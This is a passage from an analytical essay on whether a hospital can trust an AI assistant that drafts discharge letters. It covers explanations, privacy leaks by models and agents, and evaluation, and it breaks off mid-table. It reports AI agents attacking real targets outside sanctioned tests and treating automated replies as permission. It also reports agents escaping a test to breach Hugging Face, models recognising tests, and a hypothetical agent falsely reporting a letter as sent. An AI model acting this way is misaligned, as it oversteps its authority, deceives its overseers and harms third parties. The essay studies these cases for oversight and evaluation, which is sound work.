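Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, also rejects the demand to look inside the algorithm, but he doesn't think accuracy is enough. On his view, which he calls *computational reliabilism*, you are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it usually produces true outputs. The evidence for this includes its technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practice behind it, and scrutiny by the wider community. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, because scientists know the laws of optics, microscope users are trained, and other scientists can reject an observation.

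Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It was about 95% accurate on more than 1,850 ID photos. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that nobody should believe its verdicts even so, because a face gives no grounds for calling someone a criminal. He thinks looking inside the network wouldn't help, because it would reveal only which features produced the verdict.

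This argument seems to undervalue looking inside a system. We can dismiss the network so easily because we know it judges people by things like the distance between their eyes. If we knew only that it took in police files and was right 95% of the time, we might be impressed. Durán partly acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that a defender of explanations could object that the network ignored the features that matter scientifically.

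Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise another problem for transparency. Researchers commonly explain an opaque system with a simpler program that approximates it. But the simpler program may be inaccurate, or biased in favour of the system's owner, and checking it with another program repeats the problem. The hospital could stop this regress with an experiment. If the explanation is that Tuesday's blood test lowered the dose, a tester can remove the blood test from the record and see whether the dose changes. This checks the explanation against the assistant's behaviour, an approach Shen would presumably favour.

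Durán and Pozzi also describe two problems for reliabilism. A system that diagnoses cancer could count as reliable even after it tells a patient with cancer that she is healthy, because it is still right most of the time. A hospital needs a much stricter standard, which reliabilism does not supply. The second problem is that people tend to have only a few indicators of reliability. They may give these indicators too much weight, and it is unclear how many would be enough.

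### Whether an explanation justifies less checking

Explanations might still help the doctors who use the assistant every day, but Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations foster users' trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), they argue that an explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads the user to monitor the system less. A doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether a strange diagnosis is a mistake is still monitoring the system, and the explanation doesn't make the system more reliable. Engineers can use explanations to find and fix faults, but then the doctor's reason for trusting the system is that it works better.

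Patients are in a different position because they trust the doctor and the system together. If explanations help the doctor catch errors, the two together become more reliable, and patients have more reason to trust them. Ferrario and Loi accept the apparently paradoxical result that the public can trust the AI only if it trusts the AI's users not to trust the AI completely.

They seem right about patients but a little strict about doctors. Suppose the assistant links each medicine in the draft to its entry in the drug chart, so that the doctor still checks every list but takes 30 seconds instead of three minutes. The hospital doesn't need to decide whether this counts as more trust, because it gets properly checked letters either way.

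### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

A useful explanation would reduce both *over-reliance*, which is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting good advice.

In an influential set of experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, and showed some of them how the model worked. People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates any more closely. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded participants, while Shen suggests that a model that seems understandable can give people a false sense of comfort.

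Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

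*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared written explanations with highlighting. Its 95 participants, some of them experienced tutors, judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. Written explanations increased over-reliance on the AI and reduced under-reliance, while highlighting did neither. Neither significantly improved accuracy, and both made the task take longer. Participants with the AI's help did better than those without it but worse than the AI alone, partly because experienced tutors often overruled it when it was right.

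Giving explanations only at certain moments may help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an AI assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high. In tests on science questions and medical diagnoses, this at best reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. To use this method, a hospital would need some way to tell how much a doctor trusted the assistant at any given moment.

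These results suggest that written explanations often persuade people without helping them judge. Sources probably helped because they gave people something to check, so the hospital should prefer links to the drug chart over a paragraph of reasons. But participants in short experiments usually have little to lose, and a doctor in her sixth month with the assistant may behave differently.

### When a model explains itself

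Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A doctor might hope to read it as she would read a colleague's notes. She can rely on it that way only if it is a *faithful explanation*, one that describes what actually produced the answer rather than just a plausible story.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the hospital would have to repeat the test on its own assistant.

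It would also have to repeat the test after each update. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A customer who depends on reading a model's reasoning could lose that evidence with a new version, even one that is better at everything else.

A chain of thought is still worth reading because it can reveal misbehavior. If the assistant writes that an address has failed and that it will report the letter as sent anyway, the managers know they have a problem. They learn much less from a chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious.

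Researchers also try to read a model's internal activity directly. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues studied how several language models represent different characters and found a pattern of activity that tracks how far a model is acting as its usual helpful assistant. When a model moved away from this pattern, it was more likely to behave in harmful or bizarre ways, and keeping its activity within a normal range made it more stable. With a monitor like this, the hospital might be able to tell that its assistant had slipped out of character during a particular conversation, but not that the medication list was right or that an assistant in its usual character would never exceed its authority. The company would also have to run the monitor or give the hospital access to the model's internals.

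### What would settle the dispute

Experiments could show whether people who can look inside a system predict its behaviour better than people who can only run it, given the same time and money. Researchers could plant faults in several systems and ask different teams to find them, letting only some of the teams look inside. No experiment can show, however, whether a hospital owes its patients explanations.

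Anthropic ran a small version of this in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find the objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only run the model, and failed. This is some evidence that Shen's level 2 isn't enough in practice. But four teams is a small sample, and the training data may have helped the successful teams more than the model's internals did.

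A better trial would use many more teams and give some of them access to the systems' internals but not the training data. It would also include systems with no planted fault, because a team that reports a fault in every system is of little use to a hospital. Some of the faults should appear only in situations that a tester is unlikely to think of. If the teams that can only run the systems find those faults just as often and as cheaply as the other teams, the hospital can spend its money on testing. If they keep missing them, the hospital should ask the company who has examined the assistant's internals and what they found.

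## What privacy adds and where it conflicts with the other aims

Examining the assistant's internals might show how it turns a record into a letter, but not what happens to the copy of the record on the company's servers. Good explanations and accurate letters won't reassure a patient who worries about that copy.

### Why a clean record proves little

A hospital can replace a letter that gives the wrong dose, but it can't make a physiotherapist forget that a patient had a psychiatric admission, or recall a file that a stranger has copied. Patients also have to hand over their information before they can see how others will handle it, and most need the treatment too much to refuse.

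Leaks are hard to notice, too. A patient on the wrong dose may feel ill, or a pharmacist may query it, but a patient whose history reaches an employer may learn only that someone else got the job. Suppose ten of the assistant's letters each year reveal something they shouldn't, and the patient has a 2% chance of finding out each time. The chance that no patient finds out is 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82%, so a year without complaints is very weak evidence that nothing leaked. The data protection officer can get better evidence by reading drafts, but she has no similar way to inspect the company's servers.

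Asking patients to accept a privacy policy doesn't solve this. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) argues that even clearer policies would fail because they assume people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. For example, a patient waiting to go home can't know who will own the company in five years.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that both the gathering and the passing on of information must fit the norms of the setting in which people share it (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2010) argues that people have a right to appropriate flows of information, not a right to control it or keep it secret. For example, a patient may be happy for a doctor, but not a bank's loan officer, to have their medical data (*Loose Lips*, 2026).

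*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters of a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms for sharing it. All five have to fit the norms. Here is how they apply to three flows at the hospital.

| | Letter to the family doctor | Letter to the physiotherapist | Copy on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
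| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital |
| Recipient | Family doctor | Physiotherapist | The company |
| Type | Old psychiatric admission | Old psychiatric admission | The whole record |
| Terms | In confidence, for general care | In confidence, for treating a knee | Under contract, for drafting one letter |
| Appropriate? | Usually | Not unless it affects the treatment | For the draft, but not for advertising |

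A simpler rule would get one of the letters wrong. If the hospital treated psychiatric history as secret, it would withhold that history from a family doctor who needs it. If it relied on the patient's general consent to share her record, it would also send the history to the physiotherapist.

The theory is harder to apply to the company's copy, because it depends on norms and few are settled for AI companies. *Privacy Conductor* describes how researchers have taken norms from legislation and from people's judgments of invented cases. But laws can be out of date, and people may accept a practice only because they are used to it. The managers will have to decide some of the norms themselves, though they can use the five parameters to work out what to decide.

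A patient can lose privacy in several ways. The model may memorise records during training and reproduce them for a stranger. The agent, meaning the model plus the software that lets it read records and send messages, may send details to the wrong recipient. The company may keep records, train on them or disclose them. Testing for one of these problems gives little evidence about the others.

### What a model memorises

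Researchers commonly use a definition of memorisation by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. A text *s* is *extractable* with *k* tokens of context (tokens are words or pieces of words) if some passage *p* of *k* tokens comes just before *s* in the training data and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p*. The model must always choose the most likely next token, so that the result doesn't depend on chance. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies this definition to patients, where *p* could be the start of someone's medical history and *s* the rest.

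In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to improve its diagnoses. Its first guess was then right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. But in 10,000 responses, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

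Li and colleagues deliberately left in identifying details that a careful hospital would remove first, and some matching ages may have been lucky guesses. Even so, removing identifiers might not be enough. When Li and colleagues read 200 responses that overlapped with the source records, they found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, and 98 sensitive details that don't count as standard identifiers, such as a history of substance use. Stopping the training early wouldn't have helped much. In a similar model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

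If the company wants to train on the hospital's records, the managers could ask it to add *canaries*, which are invented records containing random numbers. A model can't work out a random number from general medical knowledge, so if it reproduces one, it must have memorised it. The managers could also refuse to let the company train on the records.

### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can influence a trained model. Imagine two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

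P( M(*D*) ∈ *S* ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(*D′*) ∈ *S* ) + δ

The definition of differential privacy uses probabilities because training involves chance. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) allows small exceptions to that limit. Developers usually meet the definition by capping each example's effect on the model at every training step and then adding random noise.

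Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the company trained on a patient's record. If delta is zero, anything she learns from the model is at most e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. Her odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, which is a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Epsilon | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
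|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper limits on what an attacker could learn, and a real attacker may learn much less. But a company that promises "differential privacy" at an epsilon of 8 guarantees very little protection. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help people judge such claims.

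A buyer also needs to know what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model trained entirely with differential privacy, has an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). If a hospital's model had the same guarantee and one patient's notes filled four sequences, the epsilon for all her notes together could be as high as 8. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

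The guarantee covers only what a model learns in training, not the record that the assistant reads while drafting a letter or the copy in the company's logs. It also allows a model to learn general facts that expose people who were never in the data. For example, a model that learns which drugs treat HIV can infer a diagnosis from any patient's prescription for them.

Google's researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorisation, whereas they detected some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. But VaultGemma scored lower than Gemma 3 1B on trivia questions (11% against 40%) and on choosing sensible endings to short passages (39% against 61%). The researchers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so privacy may not explain the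 whole gap.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy even when the guarantee is weak. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%. Accuracy was 79.5% without differential privacy, 48.3% at an epsilon of 8 and 46.2% at an epsilon of 3. Accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell less, from 90.1% to 77.1% at an epsilon of 8. A hospital would need to measure the loss on its own letters, and larger models may lose less.

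### What an agent passes on

An agent can leak a record that its model never saw in training. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated email, calendars and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background check. A task counted as a leak if at least one protected detail reached someone who shouldn't have it. The table gives results for five of the agents.

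| Model and software | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

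These rates don't represent ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, kept only those on which another agent had already leaked, and didn't tell the agents which details were protected. The comparisons between agents are more useful. The same model leaked more in some software than in others, so the hospital should test the whole assistant instead of relying on results for its model.

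Agents were also much better at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. Medical details were among the better protected, which is somewhat encouraging for the hospital. But a harmless-looking detail can matter most, such as a request to send letters to a friend's address because the patient has left a violent partner.

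Some leaking might be unavoidable if agents are to be useful. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in company workflows, agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. But the correlation was moderate (0.40), and in the tests by Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least and still completed 97.1% of its tasks.

### Explanations that reveal the training data

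Explanations can undermine privacy by revealing who was in the training data. This matters most when being in the data is itself a secret. If a company trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, anyone who could show that a person's record was in the training data would learn that person's diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that score how strongly each feature of a record influenced a prediction. Models tend to make confident predictions on their training records, so a small change to such a record barely affects the prediction and the scores vary little. An attacker can therefore guess that a record was in the training data if the variance of its scores is below some threshold. In the paper's tests, half the records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

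| Data | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked on models that did much better on their training data than on new data. Shokri and colleagues suggest that it failed on the other two because those models hadn't fitted their training data too closely. Other factors must matter too, because the attack also failed on image classifiers that did far better on training data than on new data. Still, a hospital can probably lower the risk by choosing a model that does about as well on new patients as on the patients it was trained on.

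The conflict between privacy and explainability is also weaker than it first appears. Shokri and colleagues found that attackers who combined explanations with the model's predictions did no better than those using only the more revealing of the two. Withholding explanations may therefore achieve little if the model still shows how confident it is. But explanations that cite influential training examples are much more dangerous. An attacker could use them to reconstruct almost all of some datasets, and people from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

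Later researchers have extended these attacks. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes work that used explanations to infer people's race or gender, reconstruct their faces, and recover private data entered into a model. It also describes defences that compute explanations with differential privacy, which can make the explanations less faithful. Shokri and colleagues found that explanations based on many altered copies of a record resisted their attack better, but might describe the model less accurately.

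The hospital's assistant could also leak information in a simpler way, by explaining its decisions. If it tells a physiotherapist that it changed a painkiller because of the patient's HIV medicine, the explanation is faithful but breaches her privacy. Because explanations pass on information, the hospital can limit who receives them, sending the full reason to the ward doctor and only the new prescription to the physiotherapist.

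### Watching for misuse

To catch people misusing its system, or the system misbehaving, a company has to examine what users type and what the system does. At the hospital, that means medical records. The company could keep logs, keep nothing, or study logs only in aggregate, using software that sorts conversations into topics and shows staff only the totals.

| Approach | What the company can investigate | What patients risk |
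|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | A single incident, even one that comes to light weeks later | Theft, curious employees and court orders |
| Analyse in aggregate | Trends across many users | Software still reads everything, and a small group can identify someone |
| Keep nothing | Only what automatic checks catch at the time | Exposure while the system processes the record |

Aggregate analysis might show the company that its assistants often send messages without approval, but it is much less useful to a patient who wants to know what happened to her letter. A rule that hides small groups to protect privacy would also hide a rare fault.

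OpenAI's privacy terms vary by customer. According to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (last updated October 2025), OpenAI removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days and the logs of businesses that build on its models after 30 days. Large organisations can set their own retention period for ChatGPT. Under a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, OpenAI never logs what a business sends or receives. It doesn't train on business data by default, and consumers can choose in their settings whether it trains on theirs. OpenAI keeps data past these deletion periods when the law requires it.

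Zero retention seems best for the hospital, provided the hospital keeps its own logs. It already holds the records, so it can investigate an incident without giving anyone new access to them. But a single hospital may miss a fault that would be obvious to a company with logs from 50 hospitals.

### Promises that depend on a court

The legal exception became important in May 2025, when the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports. People who had deleted conversations, expecting them to be gone within a month, no longer knew how long OpenAI would keep them.

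The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and businesses using OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers. Businesses with zero-retention agreements weren't affected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The court reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical once litigation begins. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI said in October that it still held some data from April to September. It said only a small legal and security team could access that data.

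The users had no part in the lawsuit, and OpenAI opposed the order. A company can sincerely promise to delete records and still have to keep them. The hospital should therefore ask both what the company intends to do with its records and which ones it will have when a court order arrives.

### Reporting dangerous users

OpenAI has faced the opposite complaint in Canada, that it disclosed too little. In June 2025, its automated review flagged a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler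 Ridge.

OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026). A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult. If 100 of a company's 100 million users were dangerous, and its software flagged 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers could reduce the number of harmless people flagged, but only by reading many private conversations.

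After the shooting, Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes two academics who urged caution. Michael Geist, an internet law specialist, said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, warned that compulsory reporting would add to existing concerns about surveillance. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. By 30 October, OpenAI had gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge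 shooting* (2026).

Much of this disagreement is about which setting's norms apply. If a chatbot is like email, the company shouldn't read the messages. If it is like a therapist, confidentiality is strict but has exceptions. In many places, for example, a therapist may or must warn someone in danger. Contextual integrity explains why people disagree, but it doesn't establish which comparison is right. Legislators and courts may decide what OpenAI can promise its users.

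### Whether privacy is just good behaviour

Privacy might be one kind of good behaviour, so perhaps the managers could just ask whether the assistant and the company behave as they should, without treating privacy as a separate concern. An assistant that sends a psychiatric history to a physiotherapist against its instructions is misbehaving, and a company that sells records is breaking its promise.

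Privacy can be lost even when neither the assistant nor its developer misbehaves. An assistant can confuse two patients with the same name and leak a diagnosis. A thief who steals a copy of the model can extract a memorised record even if the assistant always refused to reveal it. OpenAI obeyed a court order to keep conversations that its users had deleted.

Someone who thinks privacy is part of good behaviour could reply that a well-behaved company would have prepared for all of this by training on less data and keeping fewer logs. That is a fair point, but it stretches "good behaviour" to cover every precaution a company could take. The managers would still have to check the training data and logs separately from the assistant's conduct. The conflict between privacy and monitoring doesn't settle whether privacy is part of good behaviour, since honesty and kindness are both good behaviour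 and can also conflict.

Researchers could test whether good behaviour predicts privacy by scoring many assistants on honesty and on staying within their authority, then separately measuring how often each one leaks details and how much of its training data an attacker can extract. If the behaviour scores accurately predicted both kinds of leak in new assistants, the hospital could save money by testing only behaviour. Competence doesn't seem to predict privacy, since nearly all of Guo and colleagues' agents completed over 95% of tasks while their leak rates differed enormously. But Guo and colleagues didn't measure honesty or obedience. Even if behaviour strongly predicted leaks, the hospital still wouldn't know how long the company keeps its logs, because no test of the assistant can reveal that.

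## Whether good behaviour in tests warrants trust in later behaviour

The hospital can learn a good deal about what the assistant does by testing it, though not how long the company keeps its logs. The managers could watch it draft letters for months before letting it send any. They would then have to decide how much a good record shows about what it will do when nobody is checking.

### The case for putting conduct first

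A system harms patients through what it does. Suppose the assistant writes out all its reasoning, keeps every record confidential, and cancels a patient's scan because it considers the scan unnecessary. The doctors can read why it did so, but the patient still misses her scan. An assistant that never makes a mistake or oversteps its authority does little harm by being hard to understand.

Conduct also covers much of what people want from the other two aims, because many leaks are actions the assistant takes, and people often want explanations so they can predict what it will do. The managers' written commitments, such as copying every medicine and sending nothing without approval, are also about conduct.

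This is a good reason to put conduct first, though the other aims are still needed, because the hospital may owe a patient an explanation and a thief can copy a record without the assistant's help. But the managers can observe only past conduct, most of it in tests, and they want to trust future conduct.

### Errors, unclear instructions and knowing violations

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant sends a letter about a patient to her brother, whom she didn't want to tell. This is an honest error if the assistant confused two people with the same surname. If the hospital told it to "make sure the family has the letter", the instruction was badly stated. It is a knowing violation if the hospital had forbidden messages to relatives and the assistant noted the rule but wrote to the brother anyway because it couldn't reach the patient at her own address.

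The patient suffers the same harm each time, but the hospital's response should depend on the cause. If the fault was in the matching of names or in the instruction, the hospital can correct it and keep using the assistant. If the assistant knowingly broke a rule to finish a task, it may do so again whenever a rule gets in the way, so the hospital should probably stop it from sending anything.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

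The instructions only partly explain what happened. They listed the networks the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but according to OpenAI, they didn't explain what the agents could do with their internet access. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that concluded the website it was using was probably real, yet treated the developers on it as part of the test. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

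One way to separate an unclear instruction from a knowing violation is to clarify the instruction and run the test again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI did this with Astra in a simulation where other AI models played the part of the internet. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Ruling the internet out more explicitly cut that to two of 500 (0.4%), and those two runs are much harder to blame on unclear instructions.

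Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A ward clerk who asked to open a confidential file and opened it after an automatic reply like this would know that nobody had agreed.

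### Whether good conduct is enough

If a trustworthy assistant is one that would do what people trust it to do, it doesn't need good motives. Good motives wouldn't be enough either, as Baier's babysitter example shows. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour by its coding agents to overeagerness to finish the task, combined with a tendency to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed.

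An AI system's motives, or whatever plays that role in a machine, still matter as evidence of how it will behave later. An assistant that stays within its authority only when it expects someone to check can have the same record as one that always does. It is like an employer who behaves well only for fear of sanctions.

A breach in July 2026 shows why the reason for bad conduct can matter. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents exceeded their authority, and OpenAI failed to contain them. After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

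METR thought that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The breach at Hugging Face was the same either way, but the two motives suggest different risks at the hospital. An agent that wants to steal answers is a danger mainly where there are answers to steal, and there are none for a discharge letter. But if an agent wants to know how people mark its work, it might look for the pharmacists' checklist in files it isn't authorised to open. METR's reading is an inference, since an agent's written reasoning may not reflect its real motive.

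### Trust in the evaluation

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* argues that trust based on a system's behaviour is trust in the evaluation. A patient who trusts a doctor for having graduated from a demanding medical school is trusting the school's exams. This kind of trust is warranted only if the model can do what it is trusted to do and only a model with that ability could pass the evaluation.

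Jacovi and colleagues describe three sources of evidence. A hospital can rely on an expert's judgement, but then it has to trust the expert. It can use records from real use, which are the most representative, but it can't choose which situations they cover. Or it can use test cases, which can target one commitment (for instance, by including addresses that fail) but only approximate real work.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of evaluation matters. The last row of this table comes from AISI, as reported by Help Net Security, and the others come from OpenAI's system card.

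| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked off-limits systems that testers had planted near very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a barrier in office tasks, such as an access-denied message | 64% | 19% |
| Sent unauthorised messages outside the organisation in office tasks | 8.4% | 1.4% |
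| Did something seriously objectionable in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an unsanctioned attack on other people's software in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI ran the first three tests without its usual safeguards, and AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. A buyer would judge Astra to be the safer model from the first five rows alone, but the less safe one from the last row alone. The older GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's test.

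Skill may explain part of the reversal, because a more capable model can finish attacks that a weaker one would abandon. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI's training may also have mostly removed the kinds of violation its researchers knew about. OpenAI penalises cheating during training, though it says it didn't build training tasks to match the planted systems in the first row. It also warns that the 0% in that row is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test used only two such systems.

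It is also unclear why AISI's published rate of 29.2% is so much higher than the 12% in OpenAI's card.

### From clean tests to a limit on failures

Even a good evaluation leaves some uncertainty. The calculation behind the hospital's 3,000 drafts is an instance of a general shortcut, the *rule of three*. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is

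(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* tests falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A failure rate above about 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

For 3,000 clean drafts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Suppose the company serves 50 hospitals that each send 200 letters a day, 10,000 in total. A rate of 0.1% would mean ten failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The company would need 30,000 clean drafts to bring the bound down to one failure a day, and about 11 million to bring it down to one a year.

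The rule also depends on assumptions. Jacovi and colleagues list three conditions for using data to validate a model, and each condition helps ensure that one of these assumptions holds.

| Condition | What it protects | How it could fail at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent real work | The failure rate is the same in tests and in use | The testers use complete records, but real ones have gaps |
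| Little changes over time | The failure rate will be the same next month | The company updates the model |
| The measure matches the commitment | A count of zero means there were no failures | The pharmacists check doses, but nobody checks who received the letter |

The measure can also miss some errors. If the pharmacists notice only half of all wrong doses, 3,000 clean drafts support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Or the measure can be entirely wrong, as when a scoring rule counts cheating as success. Doing so made a very large difference to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

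None of the three conditions guarantees that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 drafts were 100 near-copies for each of 30 patients, the hospital would in effect have about 30 tests and a bound of roughly 10%. Agents that communicate cause a similar problem, so counting the agents in the Hugging Face incident as 1,200 separate tests would have been badly wrong.

### When a model recognises a test

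Test data can also be unrepresentative because the model can recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). Researchers usually measure this awareness by counting how often the model mentions in its chain of thought that it might be in a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Apollo later measured a rate of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level, the rate was 50.6%. The 2025 and 2026 tests may have differed in how easy they were to recognise as tests, so these figures don't show exactly how fast awareness is growing.

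The rates may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer reports that Astra could solve maths problems without writing any reasoning, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. Noticing that a patient's name looks invented should be much easier to do without written reasoning.

A model that recognises tests may still behave the same way in them as it does elsewhere, but its awareness weakens the rule of three. If the assistant always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

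| Share of 3,000 clean tests that the assistant recognised | Tests that count | Upper bound on failures elsewhere |
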